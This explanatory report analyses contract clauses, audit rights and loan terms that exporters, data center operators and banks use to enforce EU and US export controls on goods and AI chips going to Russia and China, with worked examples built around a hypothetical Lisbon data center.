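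Since 20 March 2024, exporters of listed goods have had to include a contract term prohibiting re-export to Russia or for use in Russia. The European Commission's *"No re-export to Russia" clause* (2024) explains that the list covers aviation goods, jet fuel, firearms and "common high priority items", which include electronic components found in Russian weapons. Sales to 11 partner countries, such as the United States and Japan, are exempt. Contracts with foreign public authorities are also exempt, but the exporter must report them to its own government. Under the original text, which Better Regulation reproduces, contracts signed before 19 December 2023 could run without the clause for another year.

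The clause must include "adequate remedies". The Commission wants these to be strong enough to deter buyers from breaching the clause, and suggests termination and a financial penalty. In its model clause, the buyer also promises to do its best to stop later resellers from supplying Russia, to monitor them, and to answer the exporter's questions within two weeks. An exporter that learns of a breach must tell its national authority.

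The model clause leaves the size of the penalty blank. Kyocera's *No Russia No Belarus clause* sets it at 5% of the contract's value or of the price of the goods, whichever is higher. On a €1 million order the penalty is €50,000, so a reseller who could charge a Russian buyer 20% extra would still gain from the sale after paying it.

A penalty of that size would be even less effective for AI chips. TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* puts the international price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips at about $600,000, and reports that one sold in China for about $2.8 million in October 2026. A smuggler who made that sale would gain $2.2 million and owe $30,000. Even a penalty equal to the full price would leave the smuggler with $1.6 million. Contractual penalties won't stop someone who plans to disappear, but they may still influence a distributor with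 a business to protect.

The model clause may also fail in court. German law lets courts strike out unclear standard terms, and Baker Tilly advises against copying the Commission's wording into contracts under German law. The firm says the model leaves unclear how to set the penalty and whether to deduct it from other damages. If a court struck out the clause, the contract would contain no ban on re-export. The exporter might then have violated Article 12g and could be fined, even though it had used the Commission's wording.

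The model clause is also weak because it only requires the buyer to use its "best efforts" to control later resellers. In 2022 the Commission had recommended a stricter rule, that the buyer resell only to businesses that accepted the same ban and liability for breaking it. The model clause does not expressly include this rule.

The EU has since extended the approach to ships. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026) requires a no-resale clause for oil tankers, and Skadden's *EU Adopts 21st Russia Sanctions Package* (2026) reports that similar terms may follow for liquefied natural gas tankers. A tanker seller that checks the buyer properly, obtains the no-resale promise and acts in good faith should not be liable if the buyer later breaks it. None of the law firms describes a similar protection in BIS's November rule. Such protection would give chip suppliers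 a good reason to carry out checks, provided that they lost it if they ignored warning signs.

### What chip sellers ask for

BIS does not prescribe an end-use clause for chips beyond the written notice that § 744.24 requires, so sellers have developed their own checks. Edgevana's *Export-compliance KYC*, a roughly 15-minute online questionnaire for buyers of powerful computing hardware, asks for the buyer's legal details, the hardware it wants, the data center and the end use. The buyer must also name anyone who owns at least 25% of the company, and someone with legal authority must certify the answers.

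The 25% cutoff could miss important owners. Four investors in China could each hold 20% of a company, and together own 80% of it, without any of them reaching the cutoff. Edgevana also promises that buyers can "verify once", which is reasonable for a company that uses the chips itself. But a cloud company may have different customers a month later.

In the summer of 2026, Nvidia reportedly limited how much business its cloud customers can do with Chinese customers. At least 51% of a cloud company's business must come from non-Chinese customers, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers*. The limit applies worldwide but only to new contracts. Sales staff told customers about it, apparently without any official document. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia warns chip buyers of legal risks tied to China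 AI access* carries a similar CNBC report, which Reuters could not immediately verify. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the limit in its statement to the Financial Times, and stressed that US policy encourages cloud companies to win business wherever they can.

The reports disagree about what the percentage measures. CNBC refers to the number of GPUs, TechRadar to revenue, and Infobae's *Oracle canceló un contrato de USD 7.000 millones con una firma china* (2026) to capacity. This can change the answer. Suppose a cloud company rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese customer and 600 B300s to a Japanese one:

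- Chinese share of chips: 1,000 ÷ 1,600 = 62.5%
- Chinese share of computing power: 15,832,000 ÷ 48,232,000 ≈ 33%

Nvidia would refuse to supply this company if it counted chips, but not if it measured computing power. BIS's reading of § 744.23 uses computing power, so the Chinese customer would not be the main user under that test. But the customer's chips alone exceed 12,000,000 TPP, so § 744.24 would still apply.

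An unwritten limit has some force because Nvidia can refuse the next order, but it is much weaker after delivery. If a customer's Chinese business grows from 40% to 60%, Nvidia may have no written promise to enforce, and the customer can say that the salesperson described the limit differently. TechRadar quotes a representative of a Singaporean cloud company who said the limit would "definitely hurt business" if Nvidia applied it strictly, which suggests that some customers were not sure Nvidia would.

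This year Nvidia has more than halved the number of Asian companies authorized to buy its chips, according to TechRadar. Limiting sales to authorized companies should be easier to apply consistently than a percentage that each customer calculates for itself.

### Oracle's canceled lease to Tencent

The Financial Times reported on 4 November 2026 that Oracle had canceled a lease with Tencent, the Chinese internet company, after US officials raised concerns. According to *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* (2026), a Reuters story in Business Standard, the lease would have given Tencent about 100,000 advanced chips in several of Oracle's Southeast Asian data centers for five years, for an estimated $7 billion. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and neither company responded to its questions. Officials from Guangdong, Tencent's home province, had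 also asked Tencent to support Chinese chips, so American pressure may not have been the only reason the deal ended.

Infobae, citing the Financial Times, reports that such rentals were not prohibited at the time. A standard export clause might not have helped Oracle, because these clauses usually let a provider stop only if continuing would break the law. To cancel a lawful lease without owing damages, Oracle would have needed Tencent's agreement or a broader right, such as one to withdraw if the US government objected. The lease's terms on this point are not publicly known.

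The question mattered more because Tencent was reportedly to pay about 30%, or $2.1 billion, at the start. A provider that has spent such a payment on servers will find it hard to cancel if it must return the money. If the payment is not refundable, the customer takes a large risk on American policy. Long leases therefore need to specify who bears the loss if a government intervenes, including when no law has changed.

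Two weeks later, the November rule would have given Oracle a clearer legal reason. If the chips were only as powerful as H100s, Tencent would have had about 132 times the threshold amount. Oracle's American headquarters would not have exempted it from § 744.24. Infobae reports that ByteDance and Alibaba still have large contracts with American providers, and that Oracle is one of ByteDance's main suppliers in Asia. If those customers use more than the threshold amount abroad, the February deadline applies to the providers.

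### Clauses for one data center

Suppose a new data center in Lisbon buys 2,000 H100s from an American server maker. It will rent 600 to the Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese games company, 900 to a reseller and 500 to Portuguese businesses. The games company's chips come to 9,499,200 TPP. If all restricted-country customers count together, which is the safer assumption, the reseller can let such customers use up to 157 chips before the data center needs a license. The operator and the server maker agree on a limit of 150.

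The table sets out terms for this case. The server maker would put them in its contract with the operator, and the operator would require its customers to accept the relevant ones.

| Clause | Promise | Legal duty it serves | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of ownership | Each customer names its headquarters, ultimate parent and controlling owners | Ownership checks under Note 3 to § 744.24(a)(1) | A company register or payment record reveals another owner |
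| Permitted use | Restricted-country companies use at most 750 chips in total; nobody uses any for weapons or military intelligence | The § 744.24 threshold and other end-use controls in part 744 | Allocation records above 750; a customer's contract for military work |
| Ban on resale | The servers stay in Lisbon, and only the approved reseller may sublet them | Controls on reexports, in-country transfers and indirect access | Missing serial numbers; another customer advertises spare capacity |
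| Equal terms for sub-customers | The reseller puts the same terms in its own contracts and observes the 150-chip limit | The control on indirect access under § 744.24 | A sub-customer's contract lacks the terms |
| Usage records | The operator records how many chips each customer can use and when, and keeps the records for five years | Proof of customer checks, and record-keeping under part 762 | Records have gaps or do not match the bills |
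| Notice of changes | The operator reports new owners and restricted-country customers before giving them access | The license requirement for a change to a restricted use | Access logs or ownership filings predate the notice |
| Audit | An independent auditor may inspect the servers, contracts and records | The duty to resolve red flags before shipping | The operator refuses entry or withholds records |
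| Suspension | The operator can cut off a customer, and the server maker can stop deliveries and support, on reasonable suspicion | General Prohibition 10 | Access or deliveries continue after a suspension notice |
| Termination | A party may end the contract if the other does not resolve the suspicion within 30 days | The same prohibition, and the limits on future supplies | Access continues after the end date |
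| Indemnity | A party that breaks a term pays for the losses it causes | None directly; it moves costs between the parties | The party refuses to pay a valid claim |

If the data center is at its limit of 750 chips, one more eight-chip server would bring the total to 758 and put it over the threshold. The operator should therefore enforce the limit in its software instead of relying on the reseller to count correctly.

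Katten recommends prohibiting all restricted-country use and resale. A complete ban is easier to enforce, because a single Chinese customer proves a breach, whereas enforcing a limit requires accurate records for every customer. But the operator would lose the games company, which it can lawfully serve. A ban makes more sense for the reseller, whose customers the operator cannot see. Applying it only to the reseller would also leave the games company room to grow.

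The suspension clause needs the most careful wording. If the contract lets the operator cut off a customer only after proving a breach, the operator could know enough to be liable under the EAR before it has a contractual right to stop service. Allowing suspension on reasonable suspicion is closer to BIS's "high probability" standard than requiring proof. The customer should get a quick chance to explain, since suspicion can be wrong and a week without servers could ruin a small company.

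Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* gives similar advice to operators that provide space and power for their tenants' servers. These operators once had some reason to think that export controls were the tenant's responsibility. The firm recommends that they obtain the chips' classification and license details, periodically ask customers to recertify their uses, and compare those statements with the customers' public announcements. This last check takes little effort and does not require the customer's cooperation.

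Greenberg Traurig also suggests that a tenant that breaks the law should immediately owe the rent for the rest of the lease. If a tenant with a three-year lease at $10 million a year broke the law after one year, it would owe $20 million. Without this term, the operator could lose that rent by ending the lease. Collecting the money may be impossible if the tenant is a front company, so the operator should ask for a deposit or a parent company guarantee.

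An indemnity has the same weakness, and it does not transfer the legal duty. If BIS fined the server maker $60 million over a $30 million sale, the server maker would have to pay even if the operator had promised to reimburse it and then gone bankrupt.

Without a fine, the supplier may find it hard to show any loss. Suppose the reseller lets Chinese companies use 400 chips and pays its bills on time. The server maker has earned what it expected, so ordinary damages could be close to nothing. The contract could set a fixed penalty, but American courts generally refuse to enforce one that is out of proportion to the likely loss. For most suppliers, the right to stop deliveries and support is probably worth more than the right to sue.

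### Terms in data center loans

Data centers borrow heavily to buy chips, so banks can add end-use terms to their loans. Dina (2026), in *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan*, relays a Bloomberg report that Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase had added such terms to a possible loan to Bridge Data Centres, a Singaporean company that had previously sold computing capacity to Megaspeed. The loan could grow to $6.6 billion. The draft terms make Bridge responsible for following US export controls and the Entity List, and could let the banks declare a default if they find a breach. Bloomberg's sources described the terms as more specific than the sanctions terms such loans normally contain.

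The reference to export controls is important because a clause that covered only dealings with companies on the Entity List would have had no effect while Megaspeed was Bridge's customer. Bridge told its lenders in February 2026 that it had replaced Megaspeed with another customer, and Commerce did not list Megaspeed until that November.

Lenders also have financial reasons to care. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns that the rule can affect when a project opens, how much its customers pay and what its equipment is worth. Return to the Lisbon data center and assume that it rents every chip for $2.35 an hour, an estimate from August 2026 for a one-year H100 contract that Infobae cites. Its annual income would be:

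2,000 × $2.35 × 8,760 hours ≈ $41.2 million

If running costs are $12 million, the operator has $29.2 million left for loan payments of, say, $20 million. The games company provides $12.4 million of the operator's income. If the operator lost that customer because of government pressure, as Oracle reportedly did, and could not replace it, only about $16.8 million would remain. That would not cover the loan payments, even though the operator had complied with every rule.

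Seizing the equipment may not fully protect the bank either. A bank that seized a borrower's servers in Malaysia would generally need a BIS license to sell them to a local company. If the borrower had acquired them illegally, General Prohibition 10 could prevent the sale altogether. The bank therefore needs the original export records before it lends, because they may be hard to obtain from a bankrupt operator.

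Dechert recommends conditions that the borrower must meet before receiving money, and continuing rights to information about the borrower's customers and owners. The conditions on payment are probably the most effective, because a bank can easily refuse to pay out the next $100 million until it sees a license. Declaring a default after paying out the whole loan could bankrupt the borrower and cost the bank its own money, so the bank may prefer to waive the breach.

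For data center loans that investors buy as securities, Katten suggests describing the rule in the offering documents. Investors could then judge how much of their income depends on a few customers from restricted countries.

Borrowers can still look for a less demanding bank. According to Dina, Bloomberg also spoke to roughly twelve bankers at lenders in Asia and Europe, who said that their own loan terms were still the same. The bankers considered American banks more exposed if something went wrong. Bridge would have trouble replacing $6.6 billion with money from lenders that have kept their old terms, but a company that needs $30 million might be able to borrow it from them.

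### Making the clauses work

In Lisbon, the server maker has no contract with the reseller's customers. It can sue the operator for failing to pass on the terms, and the operator can sue the reseller, but each must first discover the breach. Some legal systems, including English law, let a contract give enforceable rights to a third party. Where the law allows this, the reseller's contracts could let the operator audit sub-customers directly. The operator can also reduce the reseller's allocation of 900 chips, which is faster than suing.

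Audit rights do little if suppliers don't use them, and a supplier may hesitate to inspect a good customer, especially if a competitor would not. The contract can make this easier by requiring an audit every year and before any large delivery, with the operator paying an auditor both sides accept. A supplier that saw a red flag and did not use its right to inspect would also struggle to argue that it could not have found out more.

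It is harder to deal with a seller that would rather not know. Suppose a supplier expects $9 million in profit from a $30 million sale and could face a $60 million penalty if the sale turns out to be illegal. Looking only at the money, the sale is worth the risk if the chance of being penalized is below:

$9 million ÷ $60 million = 15%

This leaves out prison, loss of export privileges and damage to the company's reputation, any of which could change the decision. But salespeople may weigh the risks differently from the company if they earn a commission this year and an investigation would take several years. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked in November 2026 whether Nvidia had pursued "seemingly illicit sales" to raise its earnings. ABP Live reports that Nvidia created a board committee that month to oversee export controls. Such a committee could help if compliance staff report to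 it directly and it can stop a sale.

BIS's presumption of knowledge makes it less useful for suppliers to ignore warning signs, but it does little when a customer gives a false answer that the supplier doesn't want to check. Banks could provide a second check, but they too earn more when the borrower's business grows.

Customers may object that usage records reveal their plans. A games company that suddenly doubles its computing power may be preparing a release that it doesn't want a supplier to know about. The records in the Lisbon contract show only who could use how many chips and when, and the operator needs most of that for billing. The server maker needs only the audited total for restricted-country customers.

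Those totals are good evidence on the 750-chip limit, but they don't show whether a Portuguese customer is training a model for a company in China. To find out, the operator would have to ask for the customer's contracts or look at its work, which many customers would refuse. A reasonable compromise is to require a signed statement from every customer and ask for contracts only when a customer rents several hundred chips or its public announcements contradict what it signed.
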